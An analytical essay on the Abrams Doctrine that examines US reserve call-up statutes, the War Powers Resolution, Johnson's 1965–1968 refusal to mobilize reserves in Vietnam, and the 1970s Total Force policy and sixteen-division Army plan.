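# Force structures that make war require public mobilization, from the Abrams Doctrine onward

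## Reserve forces, call-up laws and the claimed check on war

The Abrams Doctrine is the claim that the US Army, after the Vietnam War, arranged its forces so that no president could fight a large war without calling part-time soldiers away from their civilian lives. It is named after General Creighton Abrams, the Army's chief of staff in the early 1970s, though it is disputed whether he meant to limit presidents. According to this claim, the Army put so many of its truck companies, hospitals and fuel units in the part-time force that it could not fight a large war without them. A call-up would affect people in towns all over the country, giving them, their families and their employers a reason to ask whether the war is worth fighting.

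The Abrams Doctrine is one of several arrangements that make war depend on the participation of ordinary citizens, of which conscription is the best known. The subject has become current again because armed forces are giving more of their work to uncrewed vehicles and software, which reduces the number of people they need to call up. Judging the claim that the doctrine acts as a check on war, or any newer version of that claim, requires some knowledge of how US forces divide into full-time and part-time members and of the laws under which people move from one group to the other.

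### Full-time and part-time forces

Except for the Space Force, which manages full-time and part-time members together, each US armed service has an active component, whose members serve full-time, and one or two reserve components, whose members mostly serve part-time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Personnel Issues* (2026) lists seven reserve components: the Army and Air National Guard, and the federal reserves of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Coast Guard. A typical reservist holds a civilian job and trains one weekend a month and two weeks a year. Reservists on that schedule belong to the Selected Reserve and are usually the first called up. The Individual Ready Reserve consists of trained people who no longer have to drill but whom the services can still recall. These two groups make up nearly all of what the law calls the Ready Reserve.

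Congress sets each component's end strength, the number of people it may have at the end of a fiscal year. The Selected Reserve, excluding the Coast Guard, had 760,210 members in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on reserve forces. Most of them are in the Army, with 328,870 in its National Guard and 169,519 in the Army Reserve. Together they outnumber the active Army, which has about 455,000 members according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the Army.

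Either a governor or the president can command National Guard units. The Guard consists of 54 organizations, one for each state and for Puerto Rico, Guam, the US Virgin Islands and the District of Columbia. The District's Guard is always under federal control, but governors usually command the others and use them to respond to floods, fires and riots. When the federal government orders Guard units to active duty under Title 10, the part of the US Code that deals with the armed forces, the president takes command and the units serve as part of the Army or Air Force. In an intermediate status, under Title 32, the governor keeps command while the federal government pays. Guard members normally train under Title 32 and fight abroad under Title 10.

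The law gives governors very little power to obstruct a foreign war. None of the main call-up laws for war requires their consent. They can withhold consent for short annual tours and for Guard members who volunteer for federal duty, but in 1986 Congress barred them from refusing duty abroad because they object to its location, purpose, type or schedule.

Reservists' jobs matter as much as their numbers. Armies have combat units, such as infantry and armor, and support units, which handle jobs such as supply, transport, repair, policing and construction. In fiscal 2004 the Guard had 53 percent of the Army's combat units and roughly 40 percent of its support units, according to the Army handbook *How the Army Runs*. The Army Reserve concentrates on support. Its chief, Lieutenant General Robert Harter, told Senate appropriators in testimony for fiscal 2027 that it provides almost 70 percent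 of the Army's medical unit capability, 8 of its 14 expeditionary sustainment commands (headquarters that run supply in a war zone) and 95 percent of its capacity for hauling bulk fuel by road.

Those figures come from a general who was asking for money, and they show shares of a total rather than the needs of a particular war. A short operation might manage with contractors and the 5 percent of fuel-hauling capacity that lies outside the Army Reserve. A long campaign by several divisions looks much harder to run that way. Mobilization dependence means that a force cannot fight above a certain size or length without a call-up, so a president can avoid a call-up by staying below that threshold.

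Reservists also do more active duty than they used to. In the five years before 1991 they contributed about 3,000 person-years of active service annually, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reserve Component Duty Statuses* (2026). The average rose to 35,000 a year in 1996–2001 and 146,000 in 2002–2010. The Pentagon now treats them partly as an operational reserve, used routinely in rotation, and partly as a force held back for a major war.

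### Who can order a call-up

A call-up, or mobilization, is an order that brings reservists onto full-time duty. Four provisions of Title 10 cover most involuntary call-ups for military operations.

| Provision | Who may use it, and when | How many people | How long | What Congress does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 12301(a), full mobilization | The service secretaries, in a war or national emergency that Congress has declared | No limit | The war or emergency plus six months | Must act first |
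| Section 12302, partial mobilization | The service secretaries, in a national emergency that the president has declared | 1,000,000 at a time | 24 consecutive months | No vote |
| Section 12304, presidential reserve call-up | The president, on finding that the active forces need more people | 200,000 at a time, at most 30,000 of them from the Individual Ready Reserve | 365 consecutive days | No vote; receives a written report within 24 hours |
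| Section 12304b, preplanned call-up | A service secretary, for a planned mission in support of a combatant command | 60,000 at a time | 365 consecutive days | No separate vote; sees the mission and its cost in the budget papers and receives a written report |

The service secretaries are the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Secretary of Homeland Security normally fills that role for the Coast Guard. Combatant commands are the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. The first two provisions also apply "when otherwise authorized by law," so Congress can authorize their use through other statutes.

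Only full mobilization requires congressional action. The one-million ceiling in section 12302 is larger than the entire Selected Reserve, so a president who declares a national emergency can make every drilling reservist in the country liable for up to two years of duty without a vote in Congress. Short of full mobilization, the call-up laws require an executive act and sometimes a report, but they don't force Congress to decide on war.

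The call-up laws used to guarantee Congress a larger role. The 1952 law behind section 12302 had no effect until Congress determined how many reservists the country needed, but Congress dropped that condition later in the decade. In November 1973, Congress required presidents to report, generally every six months, on why each unit was still on duty, where it was and how it was performing. It repealed that requirement in November 2003, while reservists were serving in Iraq, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Ready Reserve* section.

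Section 12304 has moved in the same direction. When Congress created it in 1976, the president could call up 50,000 people for 90 days. According to the U.S. Code's history of the section, Congress raised the ceiling to 100,000 in 1980 and 200,000 in 1986, and the time limit to 270 days in 1994 and 365 in 2006. Congress could once end such a call-up by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto, but since 1986 it has had to pass a law. In 2023 Congress removed the words tying these call-ups to a "named operational mission."

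The preplanned call-up dates from 2011. The section of the U.S. Code that governs it, *Selected Reserve* (2023), normally requires the service to include the mission, its expected length and its cost in the defense budget. Congress therefore sees these deployments early, but as entries in a very large set of budget documents.

Section 12301(d) also lets the services put any reservist on active duty at any time, without an emergency or a presidential finding, if the reservist agrees. Guard members need their governor's consent as well. The subsection sets no limit on numbers. Volunteers can therefore fill some of the gaps that would otherwise require an involuntary call-up.

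The Congressional Research Service describes the remaining limits as a check on a president's ability to draw on military personnel, and it cautions that loosening them could reduce Congress's role in defense policy. Bills now in Congress would merge the approximately 27 legal bases for reserve duty into four categories. The National Guard's association, NGAUS (2026), lists the 24-month and one-million limits among the features the reform would keep.

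### The War Powers Resolution

A call-up supplies people for a war but does not authorize the fighting, which comes under a different law. That law, the *War Powers Resolution* (1973), was passed by Congress over President Nixon's veto and applies to both active and reserve troops.

Without a declaration of war, a president who sends forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, must report in writing to the leaders of both houses within 48 hours. The report gives the reasons, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration. Presidents must also report when they send a combat-equipped force into a foreign country or substantially enlarge one already there, but these reports do not start a time limit. The rule on entering a foreign country exempts deployments solely for supply, replacement, repair or training, so some support units could go abroad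 ahead of a war without triggering that rule.

The time limit applies to hostilities. The president must stop using the forces 60 days after he submits the report, or after it was due if that is earlier, unless Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the operation or extended the period by law, or cannot meet because of an armed attack on the United States. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies in writing that the safety of the troops requires it while he is withdrawing them. Because the report is due within two days of the start of fighting, unauthorized fighting can last at most 62 days, or 92 with the withdrawal period.

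The War Powers Resolution's time limit is stronger on paper than anything in the call-up laws, because Congress can end a war by doing nothing. Funding the war does not count as consent unless the spending law expressly authorizes the hostilities. But the resolution sets no penalty for a president who continues past the limit, and it does not define "hostilities". Administrations have used that gap to argue that the limit did not apply to the Libya air campaign of 2011 or the boat strikes that began in 2025.

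Congress can also try to stop a war before the 60 days are up. The resolution lets Congress order withdrawal by concurrent resolution, but a later Supreme Court decision put that power in doubt. Congress then created a fast procedure for joint resolutions or bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025). A president can veto those, so in practice opponents of a war may need two-thirds of both houses.

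The call-up laws let a president keep reservists on duty for one or two years, but under the War Powers Resolution he may continue a war on his own authority for only about two months. Sections 12304 and 12304b both state that they leave the resolution unchanged.

### The claimed check, link by link

Supporters of the Abrams Doctrine claim a check on war beyond these statutes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Total Force Policy and the Abrams Doctrine* describes their view as an "extra-Constitutional tripwire", in which large call-ups affect communities across the country and so engage the public in the decision. The same essay finds little evidence that reserve forces have ever constrained a president. The claim depends on four links, each of which must lead to the next, and separating them helps show where it holds or fails in a given war.

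The first is military necessity, meaning that the armed forces cannot fight the war at the size and length the president wants without calling up reservists. A war of that scale fought with active units, volunteers, contractors or draftees would be evidence against this. The use of reservists does not prove they were needed, since commanders may use them because they are cheaper or because a rotation schedule has made them available. Better evidence would be a task that the active component could not have done, such as hauling fuel for several divisions.

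Next, the call-up has to be a visible public act. Some call-ups clearly are. GAO's *DOD Actions Needed to Improve the Efficiency of Mobilizations for Reserve Forces* (2003), a report by Congress's auditors, recounts that President George W. Bush proclaimed a national emergency three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and announced in the same proclamation that he would use section 12302. Others go almost unnoticed. In April 2020 President Trump signed an order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, calling up no more than 200 reservists for a counternarcotics operation. In 2023 President Biden invoked section 12302, with its million-person ceiling, under an existing emergency over drug trafficking. Evidence that large numbers of reservists reached a war through volunteer orders, routine rotations or an old emergency declaration would count against this link. A call-up also cannot warn anyone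 beforehand if it comes after the bombing has started.

Visibility is useful only if the call-up leads citizens and Congress to weigh the war. They may approve of it or oppose it, since the doctrine is meant to produce public engagement and not a particular verdict. But wars attract attention anyway, so if a war with a large call-up produced no more hearings, votes or movement in opinion than a similar war without one, the call-up would have added nothing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute predicts that most active-duty soldiers will be based in the United States and married to people with civilian jobs, so that their ties to local communities may come close to those of reservists. This is a reason to expect the difference between wars with and without a call-up to shrink.

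Finally, public or congressional judgment has to be able to stop or change the war, for instance by making a president seek a vote, send fewer troops or set an end date. A war that continued unchanged despite sustained opposition would be evidence against this link. Success is harder to detect, because a president's decision not to start a war leaves little evidence except records of the deliberations, when those exist.

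They can also show that a president feared a call-up and went to war by other means, with draftees, a smaller force or air power alone. The reserves then influenced the war, but the call-up that was supposed to make the public judge it never happened, so the case counts against the doctrine.

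## Vietnam: Johnson's refusal to call up the reserves, 1965–1968

The lesson behind the Abrams Doctrine comes from the Vietnam War. President Lyndon Johnson raised the US force in South Vietnam from about 75,000 in July 1965 to 549,500 in 1968 (Poole 2012, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1965-1968*, an official history). He did this without an involuntary reserve call-up until 1968, although his secretary of defense and his generals had advised one at the start. Surviving recordings of his telephone calls and notes from his meetings show, almost day by day, how he decided against it.

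### The decision of July 1965

On 7 June 1965 General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, asked Washington to more than double his troops because South Vietnam's army seemed close to collapse. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military heads of the services, backed him unanimously three days later. *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 10 June 1965*, by Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews, transcribes the call in which Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told President Johnson of the chiefs' support. McNamara, who preferred a smaller force at that point, said that he had a definite limit to the commitment in mind and that the chiefs did not.

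By 2 July 1965 McNamara wanted both the larger force and a reserve call-up. In a second call, transcribed in *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965* (Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews), he said that Johnson already had the authority to call up reservists but would almost surely want to ask Congress for more. The request would be "a vehicle for drawing together support". McNamara had made such a request at a U.S. Senate hearing in 1962, when he asked for power to call up as many as 150,000 reservists for 12 months after a similar law from 1961 had expired.

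Johnson said that this made sense, but he expected a long debate whether or not he went back to Congress. In August 1964, after reported attacks on US ships, Congress had passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which approved "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on US forces. Johnson admitted to McNamara that when they asked for the resolution "we had no intention of committing this many ground troops".

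McNamara then flew to Saigon, and on 20 July he sent Johnson a memorandum. Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson* lists its troop figures as about 175,000 in Vietnam in 1965 and perhaps 100,000 more in early 1966. McNamara thought US deaths might reach 500 a month by the end of 1965 but that the public would still support the program.

McNamara recommended calling up 235,000 reservists and replacing them with regulars a year later, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Notes of Meeting* for 21 July 1965. Under his plan, the armed forces would have about 600,000 additional men by mid-1966. He tied the call-up to rebuilding the forces at home as some 200,000 troops left for Vietnam, so many of the reservists might never have gone there.

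At that meeting, Johnson asked about the reasons for the call-up, the expected results and the alternatives. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued that the United States could not win and should let the South Vietnamese government ask it to leave. When Johnson met the Joint Chiefs on 22 July, the Marine commandant, General Wallace Greene, estimated that the war would take 500,000 troops. At Camp David that weekend, Clark Clifford, an outside adviser, also predicted a need for 500,000 troops, with 50,000 killed, according to Herring's *The War Bells Have Rung* (2015), a history based on the recordings.

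Johnson had largely made up his mind by Monday 26 July, when he telephoned his old mentor, Senator Richard Russell of Georgia. Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews transcribe the call in *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 26 July 1965*. Johnson said he would send the troops in increments of 30,000 or 40,000, double the draft and look at the reserves again in January. Calling them up now, he said, was "too dramatic". Russell replied that the other side understood a call-up and had understood the one over Berlin in 1961. He later returned to the point, saying that it had a good psychological effect, but Johnson did not change his mind.

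Newspapers soon reported that Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, had talked Johnson out of a call-up at a meeting on 27 July. In *Remarks to Members of the Press at the LBJ Ranch*, Johnson (1965) called the story untrue and said that Mansfield had never mentioned the reserves. The recording from the day before supports his account, at least on the timing.

Johnson announced the decision on 28 July, at a press conference the White House set for noon to limit attention. History on the Net's *Why We Are in Vietnam* (1965) reproduces the text. Johnson said the force would grow from 75,000 to 125,000 "almost immediately", with more to follow, and monthly draft calls would rise from 17,000 to 35,000. Calling up reserve units was "not essential" for now. He had told Russell he would authorize twice the 50,000 additional men he announced, and when reporters asked, he denied any change of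 policy.

### Why he refused

Johnson himself said he was worried about how the Soviet Union and China would react. He told Russell that a call-up would push North Vietnam to demand commitments that Moscow had so far withheld. The next day, as Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews record in *Lyndon Johnson and Mike Mansfield on 27 July 1965*, he told Mansfield that he was taking "the soft line" and that the Russians and Chinese would stay calm if he did not dramatize the war. In his memoir, excerpted in *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, Johnson likewise wrote that he did not want to make "threatening noises" by calling up large numbers of reservists.

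Secretary of State Dean Rusk also feared escalation and wanted a low-key announcement, so Johnson probably did not invent this worry. But the fear of escalation does less to explain why he ruled out reservists in particular. When Russell said that Hanoi would see the lack of a call-up as weakness, Johnson answered that 100,000 troops would make the point, perhaps too well. A call-up might still have alarmed Moscow more, since it would have suggested a much larger war to come, but Johnson was plainly willing to send a strong signal by other means.

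Herring believes that domestic politics mattered most, but concedes that historians can only speculate. Medicare and the voting rights bill, two central parts of Johnson's Great Society program, were still before Congress in July, and a fight over the war could have endangered them and later legislation. The evidence for this motive is mostly circumstantial. On 21 July Johnson complained that the war was crowding his economic and health projects out of the news, but he did not mention them to Russell or Mansfield when he explained his decision.

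Johnson's wish to keep Congress out of the decision is much better documented. In the call with Russell, he said repeatedly that he needed no legislation or appropriation, and he pressed the senator to agree that there should be no joint session. The program that required mobilization would have cost an estimated $8 billion. Johnson eventually asked for only $1.7 billion, a week after the announcement, according to an Associated Press report, *Men and Funds*, in the newspaper archive Papers Past. *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions*, a scholarly chapter on McNamara, argues that Johnson avoided economic trade-offs that might have prevented the inflation the war caused.

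Resistance from reservists was a further problem. Herring notes that Johnson remembered the political fallout from President Kennedy's 1961 call-up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Origins of the Total Force* (2011) adds that members of Congress were hearing from the families of young men who had joined the reserves to escape the draft and did not want to go.

Berggren (2013), in *Hell No! They Won't Go!*, a thesis on the Army's reserves, concludes that both domestic and foreign effects influenced Johnson, and that he used decisions about forces to manage what the public, Congress and other governments believed he intended. That seems right, and it makes a precise ranking of his motives less important, because each one depended on people noticing a call-up. Johnson therefore agreed with the doctrine's later supporters on the second link in its chain, that a call-up is a visible public act.

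"I think it commits me where I can't get out," Johnson told Russell about a reserve call-up, in the same conversation in which he promised to look for a way out of Vietnam. He may have been telling a skeptical senator what he wanted to hear, as Herring warns he often did. If he meant it, he saw a call-up more as a commitment that would make the war harder to leave than as a restraint. A president who takes 235,000 people from their jobs has to show them a result, and that could push him toward escalation as easily as toward restraint.

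### Fighting with draftees

The draft let Johnson enlarge the armed forces without calling up the reserves. The government could conscript young men month by month through the Selective Service system and raise the quota without a new law. The administration planned to add 340,000 people to the armed forces through the draft and recruiting. Robert Moore, a student journalist at the University of Michigan, reported that summer that the new quota was the highest since the Korean War and would exhaust the pool of 80,000 available unmarried men in less than three months. About 18,000 students at his university had deferments, and he wrote for readers who wanted to know how to avoid being drafted.

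The Pentagon also widened the pool of eligible men. In *Project One Hundred Thousand*, McNamara (1967) told Johnson that the services had been disqualifying 35 percent of the country's young men, and that he had eased the mental standards in September 1965 and again in March 1966. He presented this as a way to help rejected men through better training, but it also supplied soldiers to an Army that grew from 965,000 people in 1964 to 1,527,000 in 1968.

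In a March 1966 report in Papers Past, McNamara called the war effort "unique in our military history" because the country had not mobilized for it. That July, in *Press Conference at the LBJ Ranch*, Johnson (1966) read out a report in which McNamara boasted that no earlier expansion had been so fast and effective without reservists or emergency economic controls.

Johnson's refusal left the Army less experienced, because it built new units from scratch instead of drawing on the reserves. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 40 percent of its officers and 70 percent of its enlisted soldiers eventually had less than two years of service. Breakdowns in discipline followed. Reservists would have been older and better trained, though it is uncertain how many Army reserve units were fit to fight in 1965.

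A 1955 law let men with no military experience meet their service obligation by enlisting in the reserves. Once it was clear that Johnson would not call these units up, joining one became a fairly safe way to avoid Vietnam. Career Guardsmen resented the reputation this gave them. Johnson's policy probably also made a later call-up harder, since the units were filling with men who had joined to stay home.

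Vietnam is therefore evidence against the first link, the idea that military necessity automatically forces a president to call up the reserves. The United States sent about half a million troops to a distant war without waiting for a call-up and with almost no reservists. It fought less well than it might have, and that experience lay behind the Army's restructuring in the 1970s.

### The requests of 1967 and 1968

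Larger troop increases made a reserve call-up harder to avoid. In the spring of 1967, the military asked for 200,000 more men. According to McNamara's draft reply of 19 May, in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V*, meeting the request would require Congress to authorize a reserve call-up, add about 500,000 people to the armed forces, and cost about $10 billion. Johnson again did not call up the reserves.

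At the end of January 1968, Communist forces attacked across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, a week after North Korea had seized the US intelligence ship *Pueblo*. In February, Westmoreland asked for 206,000 troops on top of the 500,000 he had already requested. Time's *Armed Forces Where the Other Boys Are* explained that the US could not simply send them, despite having 3.4 million people in uniform, because nearly half were in the Navy and Air Force, and the Army and Marine Corps were seriously short of riflemen.

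The *New York Times* disclosed the request, and opposition to the draft intensified. Clifford, who had by then replaced McNamara, proposed a much smaller step. His *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Clifford to President Johnson* recommended calling up 36,621 reservists to support a new deployment and then 48,393 more to rebuild the forces at home, about 85,000 in all. In April Johnson called up about 25,000 reservists, in 88 units, for at most 24 months.

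Some of the reservists challenged their orders in court. The Army units were not ready for combat, and only a few went to Vietnam. The Air Force's part-time units did much better. General George Brown, who commanded the air war in the South, rated five Air National Guard fighter squadrons the best in the field. The squadrons had kept the same mechanics on the same aircraft for years.

Most of the 206,000 additional troops requested in early 1968 never went to Vietnam. US strength there leveled off near the point where further growth would have required a large mobilization. This is the best evidence from the war that dependence on reservists can limit a president, but the effect is hard to separate from other pressures that spring. Tet had convinced many Americans that the war had no end in sight, and Johnson faced antiwar challengers in his own party. The need for reservists did not prevent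 the war or the deployment of the first half-million troops, and at most it helped cap the war's size.

### Would a call-up in 1965 have forced a debate?

Johnson expected a hard debate if he went to Congress about Vietnam, and Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, gave him reason to. On 8 June 1965 Mansfield warned him that if he sent Congress another resolution on Vietnam "the roof will blow off", because members who had kept quiet might now speak out. Senator Jacob Javits and the *New York Times* were demanding a debate. In mid-July Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, asked for a "state of emergency message" to end the speculation, according to *McNamara And Lodge Flying To Saigon*, in Papers Past.

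But most of those asking for a debate did not want to leave Vietnam. In May Congress had passed a $700 million bill for Vietnam and the Dominican Republic by huge majorities after a perfunctory discussion. McNamara believed that even doubters such as Senators Frank Church and George McGovern would back more troops if Johnson also promised to keep seeking negotiations, and that asking for reservists would "tie them into the whole program". *New and Serious Decisions* (1965), a news-magazine article that the CIA kept on file, predicted that a limited mobilization would unify the public. The White House's December *Memorandum to the President* (1965) records that Senator John Sparkman asked for a tough new resolution, while Church opposed one unless the war was about to expand greatly.

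A call-up in 1965 therefore seems more likely to have brought Johnson a vote of support than a defeat. The debate could still have been useful, because hearings might have revealed Greene's estimate of 500,000 troops, which the public did not hear in July, and legislators might have attached conditions. But legislators might equally have demanded heavier bombing. Ball warned on 21 July that rising casualties would create great pressure to strike harder at North Vietnam.

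McNamara's plan would also have limited how long the pressure lasted. Regulars were to replace the reservists after a year, and the draft could have supplied them. The reservists might have been back at work by the time casualties were high and support was falling. Korea also gives little reason to think that calling up reservists restrains a war. The United States mobilized them for that war, and Ball showed Johnson a chart on which public support settled at 50 percent as casualties mounted, yet the fighting went on to a stalemate.

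Even without a reserve call-up, citizens still bore the burden of Vietnam through the draft. At 35,000 men a month, it would take 420,000 a year, nearly twice the number of reservists McNamara wanted. Opposition to the draft spread, and the force in Vietnam kept growing for almost three years.

Supporters of the doctrine can answer that a draft and a reserve call-up impose different burdens. The draft took young men individually and left students and others a way out, whereas a call-up takes a whole unit from a town, including people with careers and children. Melvin Laird, secretary of defense under President Nixon, later wrote that Johnson chose the draft to avoid the political consequences of activating units "in America's heartland". The difference may well matter, and later survey experiments have tested how conscription affects support for war. Vietnam cannot settle the question, because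 the call-up of 1968 was too small and came after the public had already turned against the war. The war does show that drafting hundreds of thousands of citizens was not enough to stop a president from escalating.

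## The Total Force policy and the sixteen-division Army, 1969–1976

When President Nixon took office in January 1969, promising to end both the Vietnam War and the draft, the active Army had grown to about 1.5 million people. Many of its new units duplicated ones that had stayed home in the reserves. Over the next seven years, the Army cut its active force to about half its wartime size and gave reserve units much of the support work for a large war. It then set out to add three active combat divisions, of about 16,000 soldiers each, without asking for more people. These decisions created a military need for reservists that Johnson had not faced in 1965.

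### From Westmoreland's memorandum to Schlesinger's policy

The Abrams Doctrine is named after General Creighton Abrams, but the Army began moving support units into the reserves under his predecessor, General William Westmoreland. *Understanding the Abrams Doctrine* (Crane and Gentile, 2015) dates the start to 1969, after Westmoreland had returned from Vietnam to become the Army's chief of staff. The Army expected the usual postwar cuts. Where an active unit and a reserve unit did the same job, cutting the active one saved the most money, which could pay for weapons the Army had put off buying during the war.

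In December 1969 Westmoreland wrote that the Army must treat the reserves as "the initial and primary source" of certain extra units in any rapid expansion. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first secretary of defense, used almost the same words eight months later. The RAND research institute's history *The Evolution of U.S. Military Policy from the Constitution to the Present* (Markel, Evans and colleagues, 2020) suggests that Laird had probably told the generals what he wanted before he put it in writing.

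Laird's memorandum of 21 August 1970 applied a "total force concept" to every service. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes its two main provisions. Planners had to consider active and reserve forces together when choosing the mix for a given threat. In an emergency that required rapid and substantial expansion, the reserves would be the first source of additional people, as draftees had been in Vietnam. Laird argued mainly that reserve units are cheaper to keep in peacetime, so the country could have a larger force for the same budget or the same force for less.

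The Total Force idea came from the Air Force, where a 1967 RAND study found that reserve flying units would cost about half as much as similar active ones. Theodore Marrs, an official who had promoted reserve forces there, moved to the Pentagon's central staff in 1970 and set out to make the idea official policy for all the services. He later recalled that the Army and Navy tried to block it.

Laird could direct the Pentagon's planners but not the president, who could still raise the monthly quota, as Johnson had done, while the draft existed. After the draft ended in June 1973, a president who wanted to expand the forces quickly had to call up reservists or ask Congress to restore conscription. The end of the draft probably did as much as any reorganization of the Army to make future presidents depend on the reserves.

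In August 1973 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger declared that Total Force was "no longer a 'concept'" and renamed it the Total Force Policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine treats his statement as an expression of support more than a change of substance, and the Army's war plans are evidence for that reading. Lieutenant General William DePuy had already told Congress in 1972 that the plans for Europe went to "the ragged edge" in relying on reservists.

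The Army concentrated on support units because reservists had little time to train. They had 39 paid training days a year, and Westmoreland told a House subcommittee in 1971 that "the best we can expect is company level training". A company has roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. A truck or engineer company can do useful work soon after it arrives in a war zone, but tanks and infantry fight in battalions and brigades, which combine many companies that have to practice together. Support companies were therefore the reserve units most likely to be useful in the first weeks of a war.

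### The Soviet threat, the cost of volunteers and Congress

The Army was shrinking while its leaders thought the danger in Europe was growing. By 1970 US officials believed the Soviet Union had roughly matched the United States in nuclear weapons, so NATO could no longer count on a nuclear threat to make up for its smaller armies. General Abrams's son, an Army major with the same name, examined his father's response to this problem in a staff college thesis, *The Sixteen Division Force* (Abrams, 1975). The thesis cites Schlesinger's estimate that 58 Soviet and allied divisions faced 29 larger NATO divisions in central Europe, and that the Soviet side could mobilize 80 to 90.

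The Joint Chiefs of Staff calculated in 1970 that an initial defense of Europe would take 17 US divisions within 90 days. The Marines would provide two, which left 15 for the Army. One more Army division was stationed in South Korea, so the plans already implied a requirement for 16 Army divisions.

Army leaders also expected a war in Europe to be short, and senior officers privately thought that NATO might resort to nuclear weapons within days. This was a reason to keep combat units in the active component, where they could move at once. The Army could leave support units in the reserves if it would need them only in a longer war.

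A larger active Army would have been expensive. Without the draft, the services had to pay enough to attract volunteers, and average basic pay had already more than doubled since 1964. The presidential commission that planned the volunteer force concluded that its recommended pay rates could sustain at most 2.5 million people across the services, compared with 3.4 million at the height of the Vietnam War. Laird wanted quick savings. *The Total Force Policy and Integration of Active and Reserve Units* (2015), a staff paper for the National Commission on the Future of the Army, quotes him as saying that "manpower is the place where you save dollars the fastest".

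Money might not have been enough anyway. Markel and colleagues describe an Army study that found most recent volunteers had enlisted because of the draft, usually to get more say over their assignment. Only 2.5 percent of them had joined the infantry. In 1974, the first full year without conscription, the Army missed its recruiting goals for both numbers and quality.

The end of the draft also hurt the reserves, just as the Army was coming to depend on them. Many reservists had joined mainly to avoid Vietnam, and the waiting lists disappeared once young men no longer needed a way to do so. In fiscal 1973 the Army National Guard fell 16,733 people short of its goal and the Army Reserve 25,801 short. The Army's Individual Ready Reserve, a pool of former soldiers, shrank from just over a million in 1972 to about 217,000 in 1976.

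Congress pressed the Army to put a larger share of its people into fighting units. Legislators thought the Army's "tooth-to-tail" ratio, the number of combat troops relative to support troops, was too low. General Abrams agreed that the Army should cut waste, but he told a House subcommittee in 1974 that support was not the same as waste. Careless cuts in support, he said, are "paid for with the lives of fighting men" early in a war.

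The Army had little reason to economize while it expected to lose any positions it saved. Schlesinger promised it at least 785,000 people and let it turn positions saved in headquarters and support into combat positions, which gave Abrams a reason to cut support he might otherwise have defended.

### Sixteen divisions from 785,000 people

Abrams became chief of staff in 1972. According to Crane and Gentile, he judged that the Army needed 16 active divisions to meet its commitments without using nuclear weapons, and that 785,000 was the largest end strength he could get. Neither number came from a detailed comparison of alternatives. He first persuaded Schlesinger that the Army needed adequate forces, without mentioning either number, and later won approval for an end strength of 785,000. He then told his staff to work out how to build the divisions.

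Abrams made the goal public on 5 March 1974, when a House subcommittee member asked whether the Army's budget was sufficient. He replied that his "personal goal" was 16 active and 8 reserve divisions. The budget then covered 13 active divisions and a fraction of another. He said that this force had a "marginal chance" of succeeding without nuclear weapons and that 16 active divisions would have a good chance. He based these judgments on months of studying possible wars and said he could not reduce them to anything analytical.

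Many officers on the Army staff were surprised, because they had been planning for about 13 divisions with more than 800,000 people. The arithmetic in his son's thesis explains why. Planners assumed that a division needed two blocks of support, called increments. The initial increment supported it at the start of a war, and the sustaining increment supported it beyond 60 days of combat. The division and the two increments each had about 16,000 people, for a total of 48,000.

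An end strength of 785,000 across 16 divisions is about 49,000 people per division, the lowest figure since 1950. Sixteen full sets, at 48,000 people each, would take 768,000 and leave 17,000 for the rest of the Army, including schools, depots, bases, headquarters and recruit training. The table applies the same planning figure to the Army of 1964, which had 16 divisions and 969,000 people, and to the 13-division force that Abrams wanted to enlarge.

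| | 1964 | 13 divisions, 1974 | 16 divisions, planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| End strength | 969,000 | 785,000 | 785,000 |
| People per division | 60,600 | 60,400 | 49,100 |
| People needed for full sets | 768,000 | 624,000 | 768,000 |
| People left for everything else | 201,000 | 161,000 | 17,000 |

With 13 divisions, the Army of 1974 had almost as many people per division as it had before Vietnam. Three more divisions with full support would have taken another 144,000 people, more than the Army could find by trimming its headquarters. General Frederick Weyand, who succeeded Abrams as chief of staff, said the Army had to convert about 26,000 support positions. Markel and colleagues give 50,000. Even 50,000 is only about a third of the 144,000 needed, so most of the support for a larger force had to come from outside the active Army.

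Major Abrams reports that 26 of the 40 support increments the Army would need for a longer war were reserve units. That left 14 in the active component, fewer than one for each of its 16 divisions. If all 16 had gone to war, at least two would have depended on reservists even for their initial support, and none of the 16 would have had an active sustaining increment. This is the best numerical evidence for the doctrine's first premise, that a war on that scale required a call-up.

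The fourteen active increments were enough to give seven divisions two each, so on paper a president could have sent seven divisions to fight for more than 60 days without calling up any reserve support units. In practice the limit was probably lower, because some active support was committed to Europe and Korea, and a shortage in a single specialty, such as fuel trucks, can stop an otherwise well-supported force. Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that the new structure made a call-up unavoidable for anything beyond "a limited contingency". That seems right for a war with the Soviet Union, but seven divisions would have been a large force for most other wars.

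Schlesinger suspected that the Army had created the 48,000 planning figure to justify a larger end strength, and in 1974 the Army ordered a study of whether it was too high. Major Abrams thought that US forces in Vietnam had had too much support. If a division could fight with less support, the figure overstates how much the Army depended on its reserves.

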